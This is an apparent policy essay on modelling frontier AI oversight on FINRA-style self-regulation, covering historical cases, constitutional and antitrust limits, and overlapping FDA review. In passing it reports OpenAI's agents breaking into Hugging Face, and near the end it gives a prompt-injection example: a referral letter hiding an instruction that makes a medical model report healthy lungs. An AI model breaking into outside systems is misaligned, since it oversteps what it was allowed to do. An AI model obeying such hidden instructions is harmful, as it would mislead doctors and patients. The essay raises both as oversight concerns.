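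The exchanges used their freedom partly to protect their members' incomes. For four decades, the SEC let brokers on the New York Stock Exchange all charge the same fixed commissions, which would have been an illegal cartel in most industries. In the late 1960s many brokers could not keep up with the paperwork from rising trading volumes, and dozens of firms failed. In 1975 the SEC abolished fixed commissions, and Congress gave the agency power to approve or review many more of the private regulators' rules and punishments, and more power to change the rules itself. The strong supervision that Mark Thomas would copy for AI therefore dates largely from 1975, after forty years of lighter supervision.

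Even the stronger SEC missed serious trouble for years. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between the buying and selling price, from which the dealers profited, at 25 cents or more. The SEC (1996) later censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and federal law. According to the SEC's investigators, the NASD had known of evidence of the problems by 1990.

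The NASD had gone easy on the big dealers while its disciplinary staff concentrated on small firms that used an automated system to trade against the dealers' quotes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*, the findings vindicated some of those small firms, which had been trying to narrow the price gap. Customers had been paying too much, and these firms might have charged them less.

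The settlement required the NASD to give the public a much larger role in its governance. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse part of that change by letting industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest behind the scandal, and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The Nasdaq argument has some merit, but the dealers had also influenced their own discipline, and brokers would have a reason to do that whoever owned the market. If an AI body copies FINRA's public majority, the statute should require it, so that members could not ask a friendly agency to remove it.

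*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) has the best data on how brokers behave under FINRA. It covers all 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts only serious entries in their records as misconduct, such as regulatory offences, crimes and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. Seven percent of advisers had such a record, and between a quarter and a third of those had more than one. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct later.

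About half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more advisers with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know how to check an adviser's record. These records are already public, so a public register of certified AI models might also do little for ordinary users, although a bank's technology department would presumably check it.

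These figures cannot show whether FINRA reduces misconduct, because the study has no comparison group of brokers not overseen by FINRA. The researchers found the same patterns among advisers who were also registered with the SEC, so the figures give no reason to think that direct government supervision would have done better. The figures do show that a regulator can have the power to bar people for life and still leave many repeat offenders in business.

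Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, is much more positive in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. He credits self-regulation with helping American capital markets outperform Europe's more centrally regulated ones. But American and European markets differ in many other ways, including how people save for retirement, and American markets also flourished after Congress strengthened the SEC in 1975.

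Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws the opposite lesson in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could do a narrow job within a public system but argues that it can never be the whole system. He also worries about rules that entrench a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The history up to 1975 supports him. His argument is a good reason to worry about any plan that, like Demis Hassabis's, begins with a voluntary phase and doesn't specify when it ends. It is not much of an objection to Thomas, who wants a strong supervising agency from the start.

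### Chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened, and in 1989 its main trade association made a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so.

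Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants, and 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and type of business.

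Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared in a stricter analysis of whether companies changed after they joined or left. King and Lenox therefore doubt that the programme made companies worse, but are more confident that it did not make them improve faster. They also caution that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

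Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Without the comparison group, the association could have claimed credit for its members' progress. An AI body could easily make the same mistake if models became safer for reasons unrelated to its work.

In two studies published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme, raised plants' toxic emissions by about 16% but reduced their accidents by about two thirds. Accidents are closer to what people fear from frontier AI. However, a company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion at its plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours, so members may have followed only the parts of the programme that benefited them.

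The industry eventually tightened the rules, telling the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the pressure that campaign groups can apply, and often use outsiders to check compliance.

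### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors visit every plant and grade it, and the industry's chief executives learn one another's grades, so a bad grade embarrasses a company. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company with a bad grade pays more for insurance.

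Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

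Rees gave some of the credit to the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had more influence after the NRC acted. It had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's top management was at fault, and within months the president and the chairman were leaving.

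INPO has also missed safety problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant while the hole was growing.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

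The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were checking the plane for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

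Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful late in development. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers did not, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

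A federal advisory committee took a more favorable view in January 2020, calling the certification system effective and defending delegation as part of it. Flying has become extremely safe over the decades in which the FAA has delegated work, so the 737 MAX case does not prove that all delegation is reckless. Congress kept the system in a reform law in December 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned managers from interfering with them.

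The most important detail for AI is that the FAA had the legal power to reject the plane but too few people who understood what Boeing was telling them and could notice what it was leaving out. Thomas's supervising agency could legally overrule the industry body, but to do so sensibly it would need engineers who could tell when the body was wrong.

### What separates the better cases

| Case | Public threat | Power to exclude | Shared reputation | Independence of the checkers | Result |
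|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges, 1934–1975 | Weak | Yes | Some | Low | Fixed prices until the SEC stopped them |
| FINRA | Strong | Yes | Some | Moderate | Many repeat offenders, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Weak | Never used | Strong | None, since companies graded themselves | No faster cuts in pollution, but apparently fewer accidents |
| INPO | Strong | Yes, with pressure from the insurer | Very strong | Moderate | Probably safer plants |
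| Boeing's delegated checks | Strong on paper | FAA could dismiss the checkers | Little | Low | Two crashes |

Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially since INPO had nearly all of them. The accident results for Responsible Care also suggest that a weak programme can do some good where its members already want what the public wants.

AI developers partly share a reputation. Nash found that trade associations tend to write codes for their members when the public distrusts a whole industry, and the public is coming to distrust the AI industry as a whole. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other companies. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely, so they have much more to lose by being open with one another than nuclear operators did in the 1980s. Those operators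 were mostly local monopolies, so one in Ohio could tell one in Georgia how a valve had failed without losing customers.

A shared reputation can also weaken self-regulation. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one company's failure partly harms its competitors, so each company has a reason to let the others do the work. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them without fixing the problem. Fishermen who overfish go hungry whatever the public thinks of them, but a frontier developer might do very well for years with good public relations and mediocre safeguards.

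The threat of government action changes companies' behaviour most when they know what will trigger it. The threat to AI developers is real, as the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed, but developers found it unpredictable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has published rules, resident inspectors at every plant and a staff of thousands.

Expulsion would be a difficult penalty to use in an industry this small. FINRA can bar one firm out of more than 3,200 and few customers will notice. If an AI body expelled one of a dozen members under a compulsory scheme, it might remove a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that could make it reluctant to act. It would probably need smaller penalties that it was willing to impose, such as fines or the suspension of a single model. In a voluntary scheme, expulsion would do a member little harm. The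 industry already has a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, and Thomas noted in Lawfare in April that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it.

A self-regulator's independence from the companies depends on its design. Thomas's levy on computing power would provide some independence. The September accord with the White House provides less, because each company will set its own standards and choose its own auditor. Apart from its use of auditors, the accord resembles the version of Responsible Care that King and Lenox studied.

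Researchers may also find it hard to tell whether an AI body works. King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law had required chemical plants to report their emissions for years, including three before the programme began. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There are also only about a dozen frontier developers, too few for a statistical comparison to mean much. If Congress wants to know whether a new body reduces the danger, it should require detailed reports of accidents and near misses before the body starts work, as a baseline for later years.

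### Startups and open-weight developers

Existing companies sometimes use a regulator to keep out competitors, as in the NASD's pursuit of small trading firms. Another example is North Carolina's state dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats. When beauty salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent them dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission objected, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with it.

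Rules can also exclude small companies unintentionally. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some that were never released might have become popular. The number of American brokerage firms has fallen by about a third since FINRA was created in 2007, although the financial crisis and the collapse of trading commissions probably explain much of the decline.

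Companies about to train their first frontier model are most at risk. If the body cost $300 million a year, which is Thomas's estimate for its engineers alone, and twelve members paid equal shares, each would pay $25 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a newcomer that had raised $200 million would lose an eighth of that sum every year before it had sold anything. Fees proportional to revenue or Thomas's levy on computing power would solve this, but neither would help with delay. A large company can sell its previous model while it waits for a decision, but a startup may have nothing to sell.

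A rule that required every developer to monitor how customers use its model, or to withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, would sound reasonable but would make it impossible to release open-weight models. Closed developers on the self-regulator's board would gain from such a rule. They might also be right to support it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The supervising agency would need its own tests to decide whether the rule addressed a real danger or merely removed a competitor.

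Each side accuses the other of helping incumbents. Gruver thinks leading AI companies favour giving government primary authority because it would protect them from new entrants, while Steele has the same worry about a system built around self-regulation. The companies' preferences don't settle the matter, because they disagree about whether they want a regulator and which kind. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give government and outsiders a structured role. That is a fair answer to people who prefer the status quo, but it doesn't do much to address the risk that a board could follow every procedure and still favour its largest members.

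The proposed remedies mostly limit what members can decide, such as which models the rules cover. The five-year expiry date in Joseph Hoefer's Washington Examiner article would also force the body to show that it had not become a cartel for the largest labs. Gruver wants legal safeguards against anticompetitive conduct. Securities law has had one since 1975, when Congress barred self-regulators from adopting rules that burden competition unnecessarily. That ban was in force throughout the years when the NASD pursued the small trading firms.

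Christie and Schultz were able to expose the Nasdaq dealers because anyone could study the price quotes. An AI body could give outsiders a similar chance by publishing how long each review took, which models failed and what it required of their developers, with sensitive test details removed. Economists could then check, for example, whether startups waited twice as long as Google for the same tests.

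## Whether a private regulator would be lawful

A private body that could keep a dangerous model off the market would hold a power that the US Constitution gives to the government. Voters can remove the members of Congress who make the law and the president who enforces it, but they don't elect the board of a private organisation. If such a board could refuse a model on its own authority, its decision might cost the developer billions of dollars, and some of its members might work for the developer's competitors.

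In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement, in which Congress had let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, fix working hours for every mine, including those that disagreed. In 1940 the Court upheld a new law under which private boards proposed minimum coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

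Under the resulting rule, which judges call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may hold government power only if it works under an agency that controls its decisions. Congress can therefore use private experts, and most of the lawsuits are about how much control is enough and when the agency has to exercise it.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use a private company's financial projections to help set the payments telecom companies make into a federal fund. The fund subsidises service for people who would otherwise go without. Duncan (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, lists the Court's reasons. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, the company makes no policy, and its projections have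 no effect until the FCC adopts them. The Court described the company's work as "just doing arithmetic". Deciding how much help an AI model may give with a pathogen would be a policy choice, so this fairly easy case doesn't settle what an AI body could do.

### Racehorses

In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under FTC oversight. Congress based the law on the one behind FINRA but did not give the FTC the important power to reject a rule it thought unwise. The FTC could reject only rules that conflicted with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's judgement.

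The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the rule-writing power in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, have since upheld the rule-writing power as amended.

They disagree about enforcement. The authority and its contractor can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. In one case, private investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The authority accepted that he had bought it before the ban and forgotten about it, but still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to review the decision.

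In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the private horseracing regulator's enforcement powers because the FTC has the final say, Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported. The FTC can review any penalty afresh, and the court thought the FTC could also write rules to restrain the regulator's investigators.

On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit declared the same powers unconstitutional. Judge Duncan reasoned that an appeal to the FTC comes too late, because by then private investigators have searched the barn, brought the charge and imposed the fine. If the owner settles, the FTC may never review the case. He compared the law to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, where anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit even though the mayor hears appeals.

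Oklahoma and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. According to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), their opponents had until 28 August to respond, and the petition is apparently still pending. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld the law in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June.

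Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, an AI body could have different powers in different states. SpaceX, one of the AI developers that advocacy groups sued in November, is based in Texas and could bring a challenge in the Fifth Circuit.

### Alpine Securities

FINRA has won most of its cases. One of its panels found that Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money, and ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine then sued FINRA in October 2022. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop overcharging, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

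In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine's deadline to request a review had passed. The court reasoned that an expelled broker might be out of business before its appeal was heard. FINRA changed its rules to match. The court did not decide whether FINRA has too much executive power, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

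On 23 April 2026 a trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims, finding it a private body subordinate to the SEC. The eighth claim, that brokers facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury, must go directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)).

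Blocking a frontier model would hurt its developer much as expulsion hurts a broker, since the model may be obsolete before an appeal succeeds. But a broker stays in business until FINRA acts. If certification became compulsory, the body could do the same damage by failing to decide, because a new model would stay off the market until it was approved. Congress would probably need to set a deadline after which the supervising agency had to decide for itself.

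### Light or heavy supervision

Critics used these rulings to pose a dilemma in 2026. In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, an August paper whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog, Kevin Frazier gives several reasons to rely on private experts: the government knows less about AI than the companies do, its procedures are slow, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run from Washington. He calls this argument serious but incomplete, because its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

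According to a Cato Institute article, a private regulator with little government supervision may hold more power than the Constitution allows. But if it is heavily supervised, each decision needs approvals and appeals, and the regulator loses the speed that was the reason for creating it.

The dilemma affects only some of what the body would do. Cato's own answer is to match the amount of control to the amount of coercion. The table below applies that principle to an AI body, but it is an estimate because the rulings behind it concern brokers and horse racing.

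| What the private body does | Government control it would probably need |
|---|---|
| Publishes tests that developers may use | None |
| Tests models or audits companies that agree to it, with no legal consequences | None |
| Writes tests that every developer must pass | The agency can reject or rewrite them before they bind anyone |
| Demands records or searches offices | Agency approval beforehand in the Fifth Circuit; later review may be enough elsewhere |
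| Fines a developer | Full agency review, preferably before the developer has to pay |
| Refuses or withdraws a certificate that a model needs for release | The agency decides, or reviews the decision before it takes effect |
| Sues a developer to stop a violation | The agency should bring the case |

Most of the technical work is in the first three rows. An agency could review a new test without repeating the research behind it, so a supervised body could keep its advantage in expertise, but it would lose some of its advantage in speed. Mark Thomas suggested in April that an industry body could update a benchmark at once, but in July he wrote that the doctrine forbids any rule from taking effect without government approval. A compulsory benchmark could then change only as fast as the agency approved updates, unless courts treated an update as a technical detail of a rule the agency had already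 approved.

### Thomas's answers

Thomas designed his July proposal with the doctrine in mind, which is partly why the supervising agency would approve every rule and could enforce the rules itself. He accepts that giving the body exclusive power to enforce them would be legally risky.

Together with appeals to the agency, this would probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit. It would also give the agency many of the powers that Judge Duncan found the FTC lacked over the horse-racing authority. He contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can investigate brokers itself, take away FINRA's role and remove FINRA's directors for cause. He expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is lawful.

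But two of Thomas's safeguards against political interference could cause legal problems. He wants to limit the agency's power to edit rules, to stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting. Limiting its edits to certain subjects probably raises no legal problem. But if a court could choose the body's policy over the agency's, Congress would be repeating the mistake it made with the horseshoe rules.

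Thomas also wants only the board to be able to remove its members. The horse-racing authority has the same arrangement, and the Fifth Circuit counted it as evidence that the FTC was not in charge. Thomas would let the agency sanction the body for neglecting its duties, which might be enough, but a cautious drafter would also let the agency remove a board member for serious misconduct.

The coal case also raises a problem of fairness, because the Court objected to businesses regulating their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected the same objection to the horse racing regulator, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in racehorses from its board. An AI body with governors from Google and OpenAI could not use that defense. Its best protection would be Thomas's majority of independent governors and a rule that keeps industry governors out of decisions about individual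 rivals.

### Who appoints the board

The Washington Legal Foundation thinks a private AI regulator modeled on FINRA would be unconstitutional however closely it was supervised. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior federal officials and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law although nobody appointed them in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, took a similar position for Cato on 3 December.

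Courts have so far not accepted the argument that these private regulators are part of the government. Under a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, for government purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing authority failed this test because private people had set it up in Delaware shortly before Congress acted and it chooses its own directors. Judge Howell likewise held that FINRA is private.

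The appointments test makes a private AI body harder to design because it conflicts with part of the reasoning in *Consumers' Research*. In that case, the FCC's power to appoint the company's board helped to show that the company was under government control. In the Amtrak case, the government's power to appoint most of the directors helped to show that the corporation was part of the government. If federal officials appointed an AI body's governors, the body might have enough government oversight to satisfy *Consumers' Research* but count as part of the government and fail the appointments test. For example, the SEC appoints the members of the accounting oversight board that Congress created after Enron, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government and struck down the limits on removing its members.

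Under Thomas's plan, the agency could veto new governors but not choose them, which avoids most of this problem. He suggests the statute might name the first independent governors, but it would be safer for developers and outside experts to set up the organisation themselves and then ask Congress to recognise it, as happened in horse racing.

### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in 2025 without claiming she had done anything wrong. The law creating the FTC allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and so the president must control it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive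 Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

Roberts acknowledged that some offices, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, do not involve executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). An agency that could block AI models would resemble the FTC much more than the Federal Reserve, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will.

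That is why Thomas expects a private board, whose governors the president cannot dismiss, to be more independent than any agency. But the rulings in favour of private regulators all came before *Slaughter*. Challengers can now argue that if FTC commissioners must answer to the president because they exercise executive power, private governors who exercise it must too. The body's lawyers could reply that the president controls the body through the agency, which can overrule it. That defence requires the agency to be firmly in charge, which conflicts with supporters' claim that the body would be independent of the president.

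They could both be right, but only about different things. The president could use the agency to release a model that the body thought dangerous or block one that it thought safe, but he could not fire the testers or change their results. If the law required the body to publish its findings, without the sensitive details, before the agency decided, a president who wanted a different outcome would have to overrule the experts in public, and a court could ask for the reasons. The body would have less independence than Thomas hopes for, but more than the head of an ordinary agency still has.

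*Slaughter* may allow another way to protect the testers. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts saying that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could perhaps put model testers in an office that reports to it, as the Government Accountability Office does. The testers could report their findings to Congress and the public but could not stop a release.

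### Agreements between rivals

Antitrust law would limit what developers could agree among themselves, even in a voluntary body that raised no constitutional problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would keep paying for the old models, and none of the three would have to worry about losing customers to a better model from the other two. A court might treat this as an ordinary agreement to limit output, even if all three companies believed the models were dangerous.

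Good intentions are not much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $100 million or sometimes more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and its customers can sue for three times their losses. Demis Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown is therefore the part of any industry plan that most needs legal protection.

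Agreeing on safety tests is less risky, because courts recognise that common standards can help customers, but members can abuse standards too. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust liability.

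Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Until it does, he would have the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. Under the act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take to carry it out. The attorney general must first find that the agreement's purpose could not be achieved in a way that restricts competition less. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies during the pandemic.

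Under Thomas's plan, the developers would use the agreement to form an early version of the industry body, which would write testing guidelines and submit them to the Commerce Department's AI testing unit for approval. Testing models for hacking ability fits the act fairly well, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A general agreement about when to release commercial models would be harder to justify. The act would not make the body's rules binding on developers that didn't join.

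Zephyr Teachout opposes any antitrust exemption. She argues in The Capitol Forum that companies can share safety information without one, and that the largest developers would use it to form a cartel free from the usual pressure of liability. Her concern about liability is plausible, because if every developer agreed that a precaution was unnecessary, a victim could not point to a more careful competitor in court. Her argument also has some historical support. In June 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them.

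She is also largely right about information sharing. Developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak is unlikely to face an antitrust suit. But an agreement to delay a release goes well beyond sharing information, and the companies could not make one today without antitrust risk.

Congress could deal with that by protecting developers when they share test results and develop common tests, while leaving any decision to delay a release to the supervising agency. Developers that obeyed a government order to delay would not be conspiring with one another, and the nondelegation cases already suggest that an agency should make that decision.

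## Double approval and overlapping rules

If an agency has to make the final decision on a dangerous model, the developer has to satisfy two organisations. Critics of a new body also fear other duplication. A company that builds medical software on a frontier model may already need FDA permission, and a developer that obeys federal rules might still have to hire another auditor for Illinois.

### The industry body and its supervising agency

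The Cato Institute warns that this kind of duplication tends to grow. It expects an AI body with broad powers to face the kind of closer supervision that Congress imposed on the securities industry's self-regulators in 1975.

The delay for developers depends on which decisions the agency reviews. The Constitution probably requires government control over binding rules, penalties and refusals to approve a model, but the agency does not have to re-examine every model that passes. If it doesn't, only developers whose models fail have to wait for a second decision, and they will usually want one.

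The FDA's experience with medical devices shows how a brief check of a private reviewer's work can turn into a full second review. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of some lower-risk devices have been able to send their applications to FDA-accredited private reviewers. The agency then has 30 days to act on the reviewer's recommendation. But FDA staff often repeated the reviewer's work, so a manufacturer could pay for a private review and still have to wait through a second one. In a fee agreement that took effect in 2017, the agency promised to stop doing this routinely. Most manufacturers still apply directly to the FDA. An agency that supervised AI testers would also be tempted to redo their work, especially in the early years, when it had little reason to trust them.

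### A hospital tool built on a new model

In a hypothetical case, a small company (the toolmaker) builds a tool that reads chest X-rays and patients' notes and lists the likely diagnoses for a doctor. The tool is built on a frontier model that another company is about to release.

The dates below rest on several assumptions:

- The frontier review is compulsory, takes the full 30 days that Demis Hassabis proposed, and ends with a pass.
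- The toolmaker needs 120 days with the model to build the tool and test it on patients' records.
- The tool closely resembles a device already on the market, so it can use the FDA's 510(k) route. The agency's target there is a decision within 90 days, not counting time when the applicant is answering questions. The toolmaker gets no such questions.

| Step | Reviews in sequence | Reviews in parallel |
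|---|---|---|
| Developer submits the model for frontier review | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Toolmaker gets access to the model | 31 March | 1 March |
| Developer releases the model | 31 March | 31 March |
| Toolmaker applies to the FDA | 29 July | 29 June |
| FDA clears the tool | 27 October | 27 September |
| Total | 240 days | 210 days |

At worst, then, the frontier review adds a month to a project that would otherwise take the toolmaker seven months. The FDA's own process could easily add as much. Its goal for the average 510(k) application, including the applicant's time, is 112 days, which would delay the decision by three weeks. If the FDA decided that the tool was too novel for this route, its usual target would be 150 days, adding 60 days, or twice the length of the frontier review.

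A longer frontier review would add more delay if the reviews ran in sequence. The 30 days in President Trump's June order were fewer than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. If the review took 90 days, the whole process would take 300 days in sequence but still 210 in parallel.

The parallel timetable requires the toolmaker to have the model before the public does, which the rules might not allow. Under the June order, even trusted partners wait for the government to finish. A compulsory scheme with the same timing would delay the toolmaker too. Starting early is also risky, because the examiners might demand changes to the model that force the toolmaker to repeat its tests.

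A badly drafted law could add another month. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts the computing used in the original training together with any later fine-tuning. If the toolmaker fine-tuned the model on a few thousand X-rays, someone could argue that the toolmaker had trained its own frontier model. Under the July bill, it would then have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. A certification law with the same definition would require another 30-day review, and the tool in the slower timetable would reach hospitals on 26 November. Congress could prevent this by letting a product rely on the model's certificate unless the product's maker has weakened the safeguards or added dangerous capabilities.

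### What the examiners would test

The best reply to the charge of double approval is that the two reviews would test different things, so a model could pass either one and fail the other. The FDA would look at whether the tool works for its stated use, including how often it misses pneumonia and whether it does worse on some patients or X-ray machines. The frontier body would look at whether the model is dangerous in any use. Its testers would try to get help with a nerve agent or a cyberattack, and would have no reason to check how well the model detects pneumonia.

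This is true of most of the testing, but the cybersecurity checks would overlap. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the software inside. Both sets of examiners would want to know whether an outsider could hijack the model, for example with a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to report healthy lungs. Both would also want records of changes to the model and of incidents after release.

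The developer could do the shared security tests once. The FDA already lets a supplier file confidential information that its customers can cite in their own applications without seeing. A frontier developer could file its security results this way. The toolmaker would still have to test the finished product, since a secure model can be built into badly written hospital software.

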